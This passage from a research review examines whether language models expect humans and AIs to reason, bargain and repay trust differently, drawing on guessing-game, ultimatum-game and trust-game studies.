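Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli read the reasoning their models wrote. In one experiment, they changed the fraction to nine-tenths and the range to 1,250–8,761, which makes 1,250 the equilibrium. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning worked out the level-4 guess of 3,285 but went back to the level-3 guess of 3,650 because it predicted that most players would stop after one to three levels. It calculated further than its final guess in 37 per cent of its 100 runs, compared with 21 per cent for o3 and zero for o3-mini and DeepSeek V3.

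When its opponents were language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it expected most of them to reach level 3 or 4. Some models reasoned that a language model would go one level deeper than a person because it had learned from human text. Kim had to infer such predictions, but these written explanations are direct evidence of them, provided that they reflect how the model chose its guess. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli acknowledge that their method depends on this assumption.

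A model may predict lower guesses from AIs without expecting them to reason more deeply. It could rate humans and AIs as equally good at reasoning, but predict that humans expect less reasoning from one another. It would then predict higher guesses from humans and make exactly the choices Kim observed.

The last step, inferring rationality from depth of reasoning, is the weakest, because a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to Nagel's subjects. Kim's claim that the models have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning" rests on prompts that said only "humans", and most humans are not game theorists. In Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's experiment, six of the eight models played the equilibrium against experts. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning played at a deeper level against experts than against language models. These models seem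 to expect ordinary people to reason less deeply than AIs, but they don't seem to treat AIs as the best reasoners they could face.

### People also guess lower against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes found a similar difference in people. In April 2024, their 72 students played the three-player game against other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against students and 23 against the models. Half guessed lower against the models. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2 per cent against students to 15.3 per cent against the models.

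The three-player conversion turns these averages into predictions of about 51 for students and 40 for the language models. The conversion is only a rough guide, because many different guesses can win in such a small group. The students also may not have been best-responding. When Barak and Costa-Gomes compared the students' choices with their stated predictions in the two-player game, only 17 of the 72 were consistent.

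Eleven students guessed 0 against the language models, and their explanations bear on whether a lower guess means deeper reasoning. Six said the models could reason their way to 0 or would already know the game. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everybody would share the prize. If all three players chose any other number, they would also split the prize equally, but 0 is the only shared choice that no player would have a reason to abandon.

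These four students guessed 0 because they expected cooperation. A model might guess 0 against AIs for the same reason, and Kim's numbers would be the same as if it expected AIs to reason more deeply.

Practice may also explain some of the difference in the students' guesses. They played all their games against other students before they played the language models, so by then they had had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against students was the first game they played. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant, although guesses of 0 remain more common against the models. Practice can't explain Kim's results in the same way, because each run was a separate request.

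The students overestimated the language models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 when given the same game in February 2024. The students who guessed 0 still won, because in a three-player game any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

### Remembered answers and fixed levels

The two-thirds game is so well known that models' training data almost certainly includes it, along with the usual results. If a model remembers that people usually guess in the thirties and works out that it should guess in the twenties, it is making a prediction from evidence. But if it simply remembers that 22 is a good answer against people and 0 is the answer for perfectly rational players, its guess involves no prediction about its co-players.

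Kim's results fit either account. Six of the 21 models had a median guess of exactly 22 against humans, which is the textbook level-2 guess, rounded. Because Kim used the standard range and fraction, the models could have either remembered this answer or calculated it.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues for a version of the second account, in which training ties each category of game to a level of reasoning. When a model recognises the category, it retrieves that level instead of working out a new one from the details of the game. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family Alibaba released in 2024, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

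In the guessing game, Teo told each model that it was one of 18 players and asked for a number. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That would be a best response only if the other players averaged about 68. But 44.44 is also 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, the highest guess left after two steps of the textbook argument for the equilibrium. The model may have started on that argument and stopped partway, which would fit Teo's account better than a prediction about the other players would. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed 0.9 when its parameters were stored at four bits each, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. It's hard to see a stable level of reasoning in these guesses, whether retrieved or calculated.

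Most of Teo's case for retrieval comes from a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in every round and can put some of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing in a single round. People in the original experiment started by contributing about half their tokens and gave an average of 0.91 fewer each round. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

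Teo then varied what the models were told about the game's length. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round than when it lasted ten rounds. This makes sense, because contributing can encourage others to contribute later. But at every randomness setting except one, the model kept contributing even when told it was in the final round. Teo concludes that the model had learned to cooperate more in open-ended games and wasn't reasoning about how many rounds were left.

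This conclusion depends on the model's preferences. A player that prefers to contribute will do so in the final round too, even if it fully understands that there are no later rounds to influence. Teo's test therefore has the same identification problem as an ultimatum offer.

Teo's experiments also don't directly show why a model treats humans and AIs differently, because none of the prompts specified whether the co-players were humans or AIs. In the closest test, Teo told each model how much the other three players would contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, and recorded the model's own contribution. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, adjusted to this information by giving about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, similar to people who cooperate when others do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.1 to 0.2 tokens more.

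A model that retrieved one level of reasoning for the guessing game and ignored everything else would make the same guess against humans and AIs. In Kim's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same guess against both, but most of the newer models didn't. Teo's account can still explain the differing guesses if the partner label is part of the category, so that a model retrieves 22 for "humans" and 0 for "AIs". To test this, researchers need games for which models have no remembered answer.

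In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built a mechanism for this purpose. They worry that models may be relying on memory, and they cite two studies from 2026. In one, models performed much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs.

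In Zhang and Sarkar's new game, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number up to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for choosing 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for choosing 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If a level-0 player picks 20, the best responses at successive levels are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model can't get these right by subtracting 3 each time, because the best response rises by 7 after 11 and again after 12.

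Zhang and Sarkar told four models how deeply their opponents reasoned and checked whether each model chose the best response. In August 2026, they reported that DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 87 per cent of trials of the ring game, Qwen 3.6 27B in 86 per cent and Gemma 4 31B in 71 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 per cent but was within one level of the best response in 98 per cent. In the ring game and three altered versions of familiar games, the models' choices nearly always matched what they had written about their opponents.

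These models clearly didn't reason at one fixed level, and they couldn't have memorized the answers because the game had just been invented. The result is strong evidence that newer models don't generally reason at a fixed level, though Teo's much older Qwen models may well do so. However, Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply their opponents reasoned. A model told only that its opponent is "human" or "AI" has to estimate that depth itself, and may rely on a stereotype about AIs.

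The models were much less accurate when they had to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from 30 of its past moves than when they were given a description of the opponent. Even when those moves contained little randomness, the four models chose correctly in 55 to 66 per cent of trials in the ring game and in less than 3 per cent of trials in a bargaining game.

The wording of Kim's prompts may also have suggested the answer. A model asked to play "strategically" against "other AI models" could take this as a hint that the opponents are perfectly logical. The phrase "advanced AI models" would be a stronger hint, but it appears in Kim's results section, not in the published prompts. Kim replies that the pattern is too consistent across 21 models to be a superficial reaction to words. But models trained on similar text could easily share the same reaction, and Kim chose the 21 because they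 showed the pattern.

Kim lists the wording, the required answer format and the instruction to "take a deep breath" among the study's limits, and calls for tests with other prompts. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used their own prompts and still found that every model reasoned further against language models than against humans.

### "AI models like you"

Kim's most ambitious claim is that models rank themselves above other AIs. The evidence is a small further drop in guesses when the prompt uses the phrase "AI models like you". Across the 21 models, the median guess fell by 1.15 points on average. It fell for nine models in Kim's table (eight in the text) and was already 0 for the other 12.

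The average of a model's 50 guesses fell for 20 of the 21 models. The average for o1 could not fall because it had guessed 0 every time. GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.1 to 0.9, although its median was 0 under both labels. The drop is statistically significant for the models as a group, but Kim did not test it within individual models. For some, such as Claude Opus 4.1, whose median went from 8 to 7.75, it could easily be chance.

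Because no guess can be lower than 0, the game also can't show whether a model that already guesses 0 against other AIs expects even deeper reasoning from AIs like itself. Kim acknowledges this and suggests testing stronger models with repeated games or games in which players have incomplete information.

Models may guess lower just because they assume that similar players think alike, which is a simpler explanation than a high opinion of themselves. If a model expects co-players like itself to guess whatever it guesses, the average will equal its own guess, and the only number that is two-thirds of itself is 0. In Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's experiment, all eight models chose the equilibrium when told they were playing against themselves.

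Kim calls the 21 models "self-aware", meaning that they can change strategy according to the type of opponent. Kim says this claim is about behaviour, not consciousness or subjective experience, and that one game may not be representative of other tasks. A November 2025 post about the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution disagreed with the term but called the results interesting.

The definition is easy to meet. Someone who guesses lower against mathematicians than against children can tell the two groups apart, but this doesn't show how well they know themselves. A better test would compare the guesses a model expects from AIs like itself with its own guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed 7.5 against "AI models like you", which implies that it expected them to average about 11. If they were like it, they would also have guessed 7.5, and its best guess would have been lower. The same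 is true of the seven other models, out of the 21, whose median guess under this label was above 0.

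## Whether models expect humans to react emotionally to unfair offers

A proposer in the ultimatum game, unlike a player in the guessing game, has to predict whether the responder will turn down money because the offer is unfair. If models predict that people are more emotional than AIs, they should also expect people to reject unfair offers more often. A model playing to earn money should then offer people more than it offers AIs.

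Playing emotionally here means giving up money out of anger, spite or a sense of fairness. Researchers usually measure it by how often responders reject low offers.

However, people can reject an offer for reasons other than anger. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Rejecting an offer in the impunity game can still express anger, but it can't punish the proposer or make the outcome fairer. Proposers chose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing which game they were in, so responders had no reason to expect worse offers in one game than in the other. Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity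 game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. Most of the ultimatum rejections therefore seem to come from a preference for punishing unfairness or evening out the payoffs.

Anger may still play some part. In *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (Gröndal, Ask and Winblad, 2024), 143 adults received unfair offers with insulting messages, and their rejections were related to how prone they were to anger.

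A selfish proposer chooses an offer based only on how likely the responder is to reject it, whatever the reason. So a model's offers can show, at best, that it expects humans to reject more often than AIs. Researchers have to ask the model or read what it writes to find out whether it expects humans to be angry.

### Offers to humans and to AIs

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026) gives the fullest comparison. It reports how six language models divided pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Five were open models small enough to run on a laptop, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

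The prompts varied who divided the money and who responded. In half of them, the model divided the money between itself and the responder, and in the other half a user asked it for advice on dividing their own money. The responder was either a person or an AI model. Each model answered every combination at least 50 times, in a new conversation each time. It gave a short rationale and then the amounts to "keep" and to "distribute". Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers that were incomplete or didn't add up to the pot.

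The table gives each model's average offer as a percentage of the pot, followed by the change, in percentage points, when the responder was human instead of AI. The last two columns split this change by whose money the model was dividing.

| Model | Average offer | Change for a human responder | Playing for itself | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33 | +27 | +20 | +37 |
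| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | −24 | −8 | −40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | +7 | +11 | +3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | +13 | +33 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | −2 | −22 | +15 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | +7 | +15 | +1 |

BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), reports in a research brief on the paper that models typically make more generous offers to humans. Four of the six models did so, while Gemma did the opposite and the larger Llama showed no clear difference overall.

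GPT-5 mini's offers are as consistent as any model's with the idea that humans reject low offers more readily than AIs do. When playing for itself, it offered AIs about 7 per cent of the pot and humans about 18 per cent, regardless of the pot's size. A selfish proposer would make these offers if it thought that humans reject very low offers and AIs rarely do.

DeepSeek's offers to AIs depended heavily on the stakes, which its average doesn't show. When it played for itself, it offered humans about half of every pot. It offered AIs about half of a $10 pot but only roughly 6 per cent of a $10,000 pot. These offers would make sense for a selfish proposer who expected AIs to become less demanding as the pot grew but expected people to reject anything less than half, even if that lost them thousands of dollars. The prediction about people would be a poor one. In a 2011 experiment in India with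 stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, responders became less likely to reject low offers as the stakes rose. DeepSeek could also have been following a rule of splitting evenly with people, which requires no prediction.

### Offers that fear of rejection can't explain

The larger Llama offered other AIs about 97 per cent of the pot when it played for itself. A selfish proposer has no reason to give everything away, because a rejection would leave it no worse off. Even offering 90 per cent would leave the proposer with at most 10 per cent, so an even split would be better unless the proposer thought the AI would reject that split more than 80 per cent of the time. As a responder, the same model said it would accept about 28 per cent from another AI.

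The larger Llama gave people very different advice, recommending that a user dividing the money with an AI offer about 3 per cent. Prediction may explain a small part of this change, since the model's stated minimum for accepting an offer was also lower when the proposer was a human than when it was an AI. But the main difference is that the user's money was at stake instead of the model's, and the model seems to have put far more weight on the user's. That is a preference, or a habit of being helpful, and is only weak evidence of what the model expected the AI to do.

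All six models also offered human responders less when advising a user than when playing for themselves. The gap ranged from 3 points for DeepSeek to 55 for the larger Llama.

If anything, fear of rejection should have pushed the offers the other way, because people are more forgiving of unfair offers from machines. In *I'm Worth More than That*, unfair offers made people angrier when they came from a human than when they came from a computer. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, people also rejected unfair offers more often when they came from humans. These experiments used simple computer players, and people may react differently to a language model. Still, a model relying on this evidence would advise a user to offer another person more than an AI would need to offer that person.

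Some of the extreme offers may be misunderstandings. The prompt gave the model $10 "to distribute", and the answer form used the same word for the responder's share. A model could have entered the whole pot under "distribute" and zero under "keep" without meaning to give everything away. This wouldn't explain offers of 90 per cent, though.

The larger Llama's 22-point drop for human responders is probably due to missing data. Its offers, reconstructed from the published regressions, appear to have been 90 per cent of the $10 pot and all of the $100 and $1,000 pots for both humans and AIs. It offered humans nothing from the $10,000 pot. There seem to be no usable answers for an AI responder at that stake, so the zero lowers only the human average.

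When Gemma played for itself, it offered an AI about half of $10 but only about 5 per cent of $10,000. When it advised a user facing an AI, the share it recommended rose with the stake, from almost nothing at $10 to about 86 per cent at $10,000. For a user facing a person, it recommended less than 10 per cent at every stake. Most of Gemma's 24-point drop for humans therefore comes from the very large offers it told users to make to AIs.

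Perhaps Gemma treated a game between two people as the textbook problem, in which the proposer offers the minimum, but played safe with an AI responder because that case was unfamiliar. Models' rationales often cited uncertainty about what the responder would accept as a reason for generous offers. But playing safe can't justify offering 86 per cent. A selfish user would earn more from an even split unless the AI had less than a 28 per cent chance of accepting it, and Gemma itself would accept much less than half. Araujo and Uhlig call Gemma's response to the stakes "curious" and don't explain it.

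Models could also have learned from people to treat AIs less generously. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained over 12 points in groups of three. The screen labelled some players as AIs, although all were people. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The experiment doesn't show whether these players expected AIs to bargain differently or thought AIs deserved less. A model that had learned the same habit would offer AIs less without predicting anything about them.

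### What the models would accept and earn

Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for the lowest share a responder should accept. The averages were 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 10 for the larger Llama, 12 for Gemma, 16 for DeepSeek, 36 for the smaller Llama and 47 for Mistral. All the models except Mistral and the smaller Llama would accept offers that many people reject.

Half of these prompts were about what the model itself would accept, and half were about what a user should accept. If models expected people to have a greater need to punish unfair offers, they might set a higher minimum for the user. Only the smaller Llama did, by 30 points. The other five set a lower minimum for the user than for themselves, by 11 points for DeepSeek, 10 for the larger Llama and 3 or less for the rest. But a model can advise a user to accept a low offer while expecting most people to reject it.

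A model that predicts other AIs from its own behaviour would expect few rejections. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open models and gave them personalities ranging from unselfish to very selfish. As responders, the models accepted 75 to 92 per cent of offers across this range. People with more selfish personalities, by contrast, rejected more offers.

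Araujo and Uhlig then estimated how much money the proposers were giving up. They assumed that a human accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent, and that an AI accepts any offer that meets the minimum the same model set when it was the responder. A proposer can then earn at most 75 per cent of the pot from a human. An offer of 50 per cent gives up a third of that maximum, and an offer of 20 per cent gives up all of it because the human rejects the offer.

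| Model, playing for itself | Share of maximum forgone against AIs | Share of maximum forgone against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 65% |

The models generally lost more against humans. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may have made them too generous, and BFI gives the same explanation. This fits the smaller Llama and Mistral, which offered humans about 82 and 67 per cent, but not GPT-5 mini, which lost money because many of its offers to humans were below 25 per cent. Gemma also offered too little when it advised users facing another person. All of its offers fell below the assumed minimum, so it lost the whole amount.

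The calculation also can't show whether a model chose its best response, because the 25 per cent minimum is Araujo and Uhlig's prediction rather than the model's. GPT-5 mini's offer of 18 per cent could be sensible if it predicted that most people would accept 15, but nobody asked it for a prediction.

### What models write about rejection

The models' written rationales come closer to showing what they expected. Araujo and Uhlig sorted these into rationales that reason from game theory, those that appeal to fairness and those that recommend giving away more than half. The risk of rejection came up often in all three groups. Models usually mentioned fairness as a way to get the offer accepted, and even rationales based on game theory often added that a responder's sense of fairness or wish to punish could make the theory's prediction wrong. In the abstract of a revised version, they go further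 and conclude that the very generous offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with offers of the whole pot. Araujo and Uhlig quote a less extreme example, in which Mistral advised a user facing an AI to give away $9 of $10 to make acceptance as likely as possible. A user who wanted money would follow this advice only if they were extremely pessimistic about smaller offers being accepted. The responder was an AI, so the worry about rejection wasn't about human feelings. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated rationale may not be the real reason for its offer, and other rationales contained plain mistakes, such as describing the ultimatum game as zero-sum.

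None of the quoted rationales mentions anger or any other emotion. The paper also doesn't report whether models wrote about rejection more often when the responder was human, which would be a useful test.

A better test for fear of rejection is whether a model offers more when the responder can reject. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models' offers in the two games between February 2025 and January 2026, using five pots ranging from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The table shows the average offers across the five pots.

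| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The names are those in the paper, but its list of model versions gives GPT-5 in place of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in place of 4.1.)

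Only the first five offered more when the responder could reject. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five didn't understand the strategic difference between the games. The instructions may have contributed to this result. They came from the 2011 experiment in India, whose designers wanted low offers, and they explained at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that took this as a description of its responder would have had no reason to expect rejection. The dictator prompt also encouraged low offers, but more briefly.

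Adding a second instruction to respond "as if you are human" raised ultimatum offers in most of the models, by as much as 30 points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Claude Opus. The instruction was about how the proposer should behave, and the responder was a person in both versions, so the models may have been imitating generous human proposers rather than predicting an emotional reaction from the responder.

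DeepSeek-R1 reasons in writing before it answers, and its reasoning explicitly mentions the emotions it expects. Polachek and colleagues published two of its reasoning traces for the 20-rupee pot. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a responder offered 1 or 2 rupees "might feel insulted". In the other, it wrote that the responder might reject an offer of 1 rupee "out of spite" or get upset. Both traces also mention that people often reject offers below about 20 per cent, so the model was drawing on what it had learned about real experiments. It settled on 5 rupees in the first trace and leaned towards 5 in the second.

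These traces show that DeepSeek-R1 could predict an emotional reaction, but they aren't typical of how it played. Its most common offer from the 20-rupee pot was 1 rupee, and its average was about 1.3. In most runs it must have either decided that the responder would accept almost anything or followed the advice in the instructions regardless. The experiment had no AI responders, so its results can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would have expected an AI to take offence too.

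No published study appears to have asked models directly how emotionally human and AI responders will react to the same offer, so the evidence that models expect humans to be more emotional is indirect. A researcher could ask a model how likely a person and an AI are to accept each possible offer in the ultimatum game, then repeat the questions for the impunity game, where rejecting an offer doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. The model would predict frequent rejections in both games if it expected people to reject out of anger alone, but far fewer in the impunity game if it expected them to reject in order to punish.

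Experiments on how emotion affects models' own play can't show whether they expect people to react emotionally. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more unfair offers after researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this link from published accounts of the ultimatum game. If so, they could presumably use it to predict people too. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models' decisions to punish unfairness depended more on emotion, and less on the cost of punishing, than people's did. A model that judged other AIs by its own behaviour in that experiment would expect them to play more emotionally than people.

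## Whether models expect trust to be repaid

In the trust game, the first mover hopes for repayment and does not have to fear rejection. Researchers often call the first mover the sender and the second mover the receiver.

Expected trustworthiness is the share of the tripled investment that a player expects the receiver to return. If a sender sends $5, which becomes $15, and expects to get $6 back, its expected trustworthiness is 0.4. Sending earns money only if this share is above a third, so a sender who cares only about its own average earnings should send all $10 if it expects more than a third back and nothing if it expects less. A sender who sends $5 is probably cautious, generous or worried that receivers return a smaller share of larger sums, so its choice alone isn't enough to work out the share it expects.

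### Iterated in-context learning

A prior is the prediction a player holds before it sees any evidence. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured the priors of 20 models with iterated in-context learning, a method that Zhu and Griffiths had introduced in 2024. It works a bit like a game of telephone, in which a message drifts towards what the people passing it on expect to hear. The steps are:

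1. The researchers choose a starting return rate, say 0.8.
2. A program simulates five exchanges at that rate. The senders always send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so the receivers get $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27. For each of these dollars, there is an 80 per cent chance that the receiver returns it.
3. The model sees the five exchanges and predicts what fraction a receiver will return in a new one.
4. The program simulates five new exchanges, using the model's prediction as the return rate, and the model sees only these new exchanges.
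5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model has made 30 predictions.

Five exchanges are weak evidence, so each prediction moves partway towards the model's prior. The old exchanges drop out each round, so these shifts add up and the starting rate gradually stops mattering. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each model, 30 from each of nine starting rates between 0.1 and 0.9. Chains that started far apart usually reached the same range of predictions within 20 rounds.

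The models were prompted to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher and to answer with a single number. The prompt had no partner label but referred to the receiver as "he/she", so the models were presumably predicting what a person would do.

### One update in numbers

The method uses a Beta-Binomial model. The Binomial part assumes that a receiver returns each dollar with the same probability, r. The Beta part describes the player's uncertainty about r with two numbers, a and b, as if the player had already seen receivers return a dollars and keep b. The player's average prediction is therefore a/(a + b). If the player then sees receivers get n dollars and return y of them, a becomes a + y and b becomes b + n − y.

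For example, a player with a = 6 and b = 10 has an average prediction of 6/16 = 0.375. At a starting rate of 0.8, the five receivers might return $2, $7, $12, $17 and $22, which is $60 out of $75. The player's numbers become 66 and 25, and its average prediction rises to 66/91, or about 0.73, which is below the 0.8 in the evidence. If the next five receivers return $54 out of $75, in line with this prediction, a player with the same prior predicts 60/91, or about 0.66. On average, each round removes about 18 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.375, so only about 2 per cent of the original distance is left after 20 rounds. This fits the speed that Yan and colleagues observed.

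The chain recovers the whole prior only if the model answers by drawing at random from its updated distribution. If a model always reported its average prediction, its answers would still centre around the right value but would be too close together. In this example, their standard deviation would be about 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the prior. Yan and colleagues describe the models' answers as averages, so the centre of each measured prior is more reliable than its width.

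The model also assumes that receivers return the same share whether they receive $3 or $27. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. If it is, there is no single prior to find in a language model.

### What 20 models expect

Yan and colleagues ran the experiments between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared the models' priors with a 2011 meta-analysis of trust games between people. On average, human receivers returned 37.2% of what they received, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. Since the amount sent is tripled before it reaches the receiver, a sender who sends $10 gets back $11.16 on average, a small profit.

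Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130, where zero means the distributions are identical. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected receivers to return less than people do. The human average is less than four percentage points above the level at which a selfish sender should stop sending, so even a small shortfall matters. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had priors with two peaks. These models may expect two kinds of receiver, such as people who share and people who keep most of the money.

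Yan and colleagues also checked whether closeness to people correlated with scores on three benchmarks. Models that gave riskier answers in a safety test tended to be closer to the human distribution, with a correlation of −0.58 between risk score and distance. Closeness had no significant relationship with scores for following instructions or with users' ratings. The safety result is weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.039 was the lowest of three tests.

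GPT-4.1 may have learned the published results, since the trust game is about as famous as the guessing game. Those results would still be a sensible basis for predicting what people will do, but they would help much less with AI receivers, which have a far shorter experimental record.

### From the prior to GPT-4.1's own returns

If the measured prior is real, it should help predict what a model does. Yan and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a single past exchange and asked how much it would return as the receiver. They tried to predict its answers by combining that exchange with one of three priors. The first was uniform (every return rate equally likely), the second came from the human data, and the third was GPT-4.1's own measured prior.

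Suppose the past receiver got $6 and returned $3. A uniform prior gives a prediction of 0.5, while the prior from the earlier example, which is close to the human prior, gives 9/22, or about 0.41.

| Prior | Typical error | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's own | 0.119 | 0.823 |

GPT-4.1's own prior did best, but only slightly better than the human prior. The uniform prior also did fairly well, so much of the success must come from the exchange GPT-4.1 had just seen.

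The test can't show whether predictions guide choices, because a receiver has nothing to predict. GPT-4.1's returns reflect a preference or a habit of copying what it takes to be normal. They match what it expects others to return, unlike GPT-4o's returns in Lu and colleagues' trust games. To test whether GPT-4.1 acts on its expectations, researchers would have to make it the sender and see whether it sends more when it expects a higher return.

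### What others return to an AI

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues used only GPT-4.1, reasoning that the model closest to people could stand in for them. They replaced the neutral description of the sender with a persona, such as "an AI", "a doctor", Elon Musk or Mahatma Gandhi, and ran the chains again. The average predicted return ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across the personas. The paper charts the average for "an AI" but doesn't give the exact value in the text.

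The persona describes the sender, so the result for "an AI" is the share that GPT-4.1 predicts others will return to an AI, not the share it predicts an AI will return. This is easy to miss because the paper refers to the "trustworthiness" of each persona. A low figure for "an AI" would mean that GPT-4.1 predicts people will feel little obligation to repay one. This would be plausible, since people in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment offered less to players labelled as AI. But GPT-4.1 could still predict that AIs would be very reliable receivers. The researchers could test this with the same method by making "an AI" the receiver in the prompt instead of the sender.

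To explain the differences between personas, Yan and colleagues turned to a theory from social psychology. It holds that people judge others mainly by their warmth, meaning how good their intentions seem, and by their competence, meaning how able they seem. The researchers wrote four descriptions of senders that were high or low on each quality and measured what GPT-4.1 expected receivers to return to them. The results fit this equation, in which each quality is 0 if low and 1 if high:

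expected return = 0.184 + 0.161 × warmth + 0.017 × competence + 0.086 × warmth × competence

| Sender | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Cold and incompetent | 0.184 |
| Cold and competent | 0.201 |
| Warm and incompetent | 0.345 |
| Warm and competent | 0.448 |

Competence adds almost nothing to the expected return for a cold sender but about 10 percentage points for a warm one. GPT-4.1 then rated the warmth and competence of the other personas on a scale from 0 to 1. It rated Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, for which the equation predicts a return of 0.30. It rated Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90, for which the predicted return is 0.43. Across all the personas, the equation explained 81 per cent of the variation in expected returns. However, GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the expected returns, so the close fit is evidence that the model is consistent, not that people would behave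 this way.

If the equation holds for AIs, their competence makes little difference unless GPT-4.1 also rates them as warm. A sender with perfect competence would need a warmth rating of about 0.54 for GPT-4.1 to predict that receivers would return more than a third.

### GPT-4's generation with human and AI receivers

An older experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did vary the receiver. Models got $10 to send in a one-round trust game and were told that the receiver was either a person or an LLM. The paper concludes that models tend to trust humans more than they trust other LLMs. An earlier draft, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?* (2024), gives the average amounts in dollars. It also has a dictator version of the game, in which the experimenter still triples the money but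 the receiver can't return any of it. The receiver has no label in the last two columns.

| Model | To a person | To an LLM | To a player who can return money | To a player who can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
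| Llama 2 70B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Vicuna 33B | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Six of the nine models sent more to a person, and the average difference across all nine was about 60 cents. Xie and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison, and some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The last column makes it hard to believe that senders send less to an LLM only because they predict it will return less. People sent an average of $6.0 in the ordinary game and $3.6 when the receiver couldn't return anything, so hope of repayment mattered a lot to them. For GPT-4 the difference was only about 60 cents, and three of the models sent more when they couldn't get anything back. As *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out, senders may invest out of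 altruism as well as in the hope of a return.

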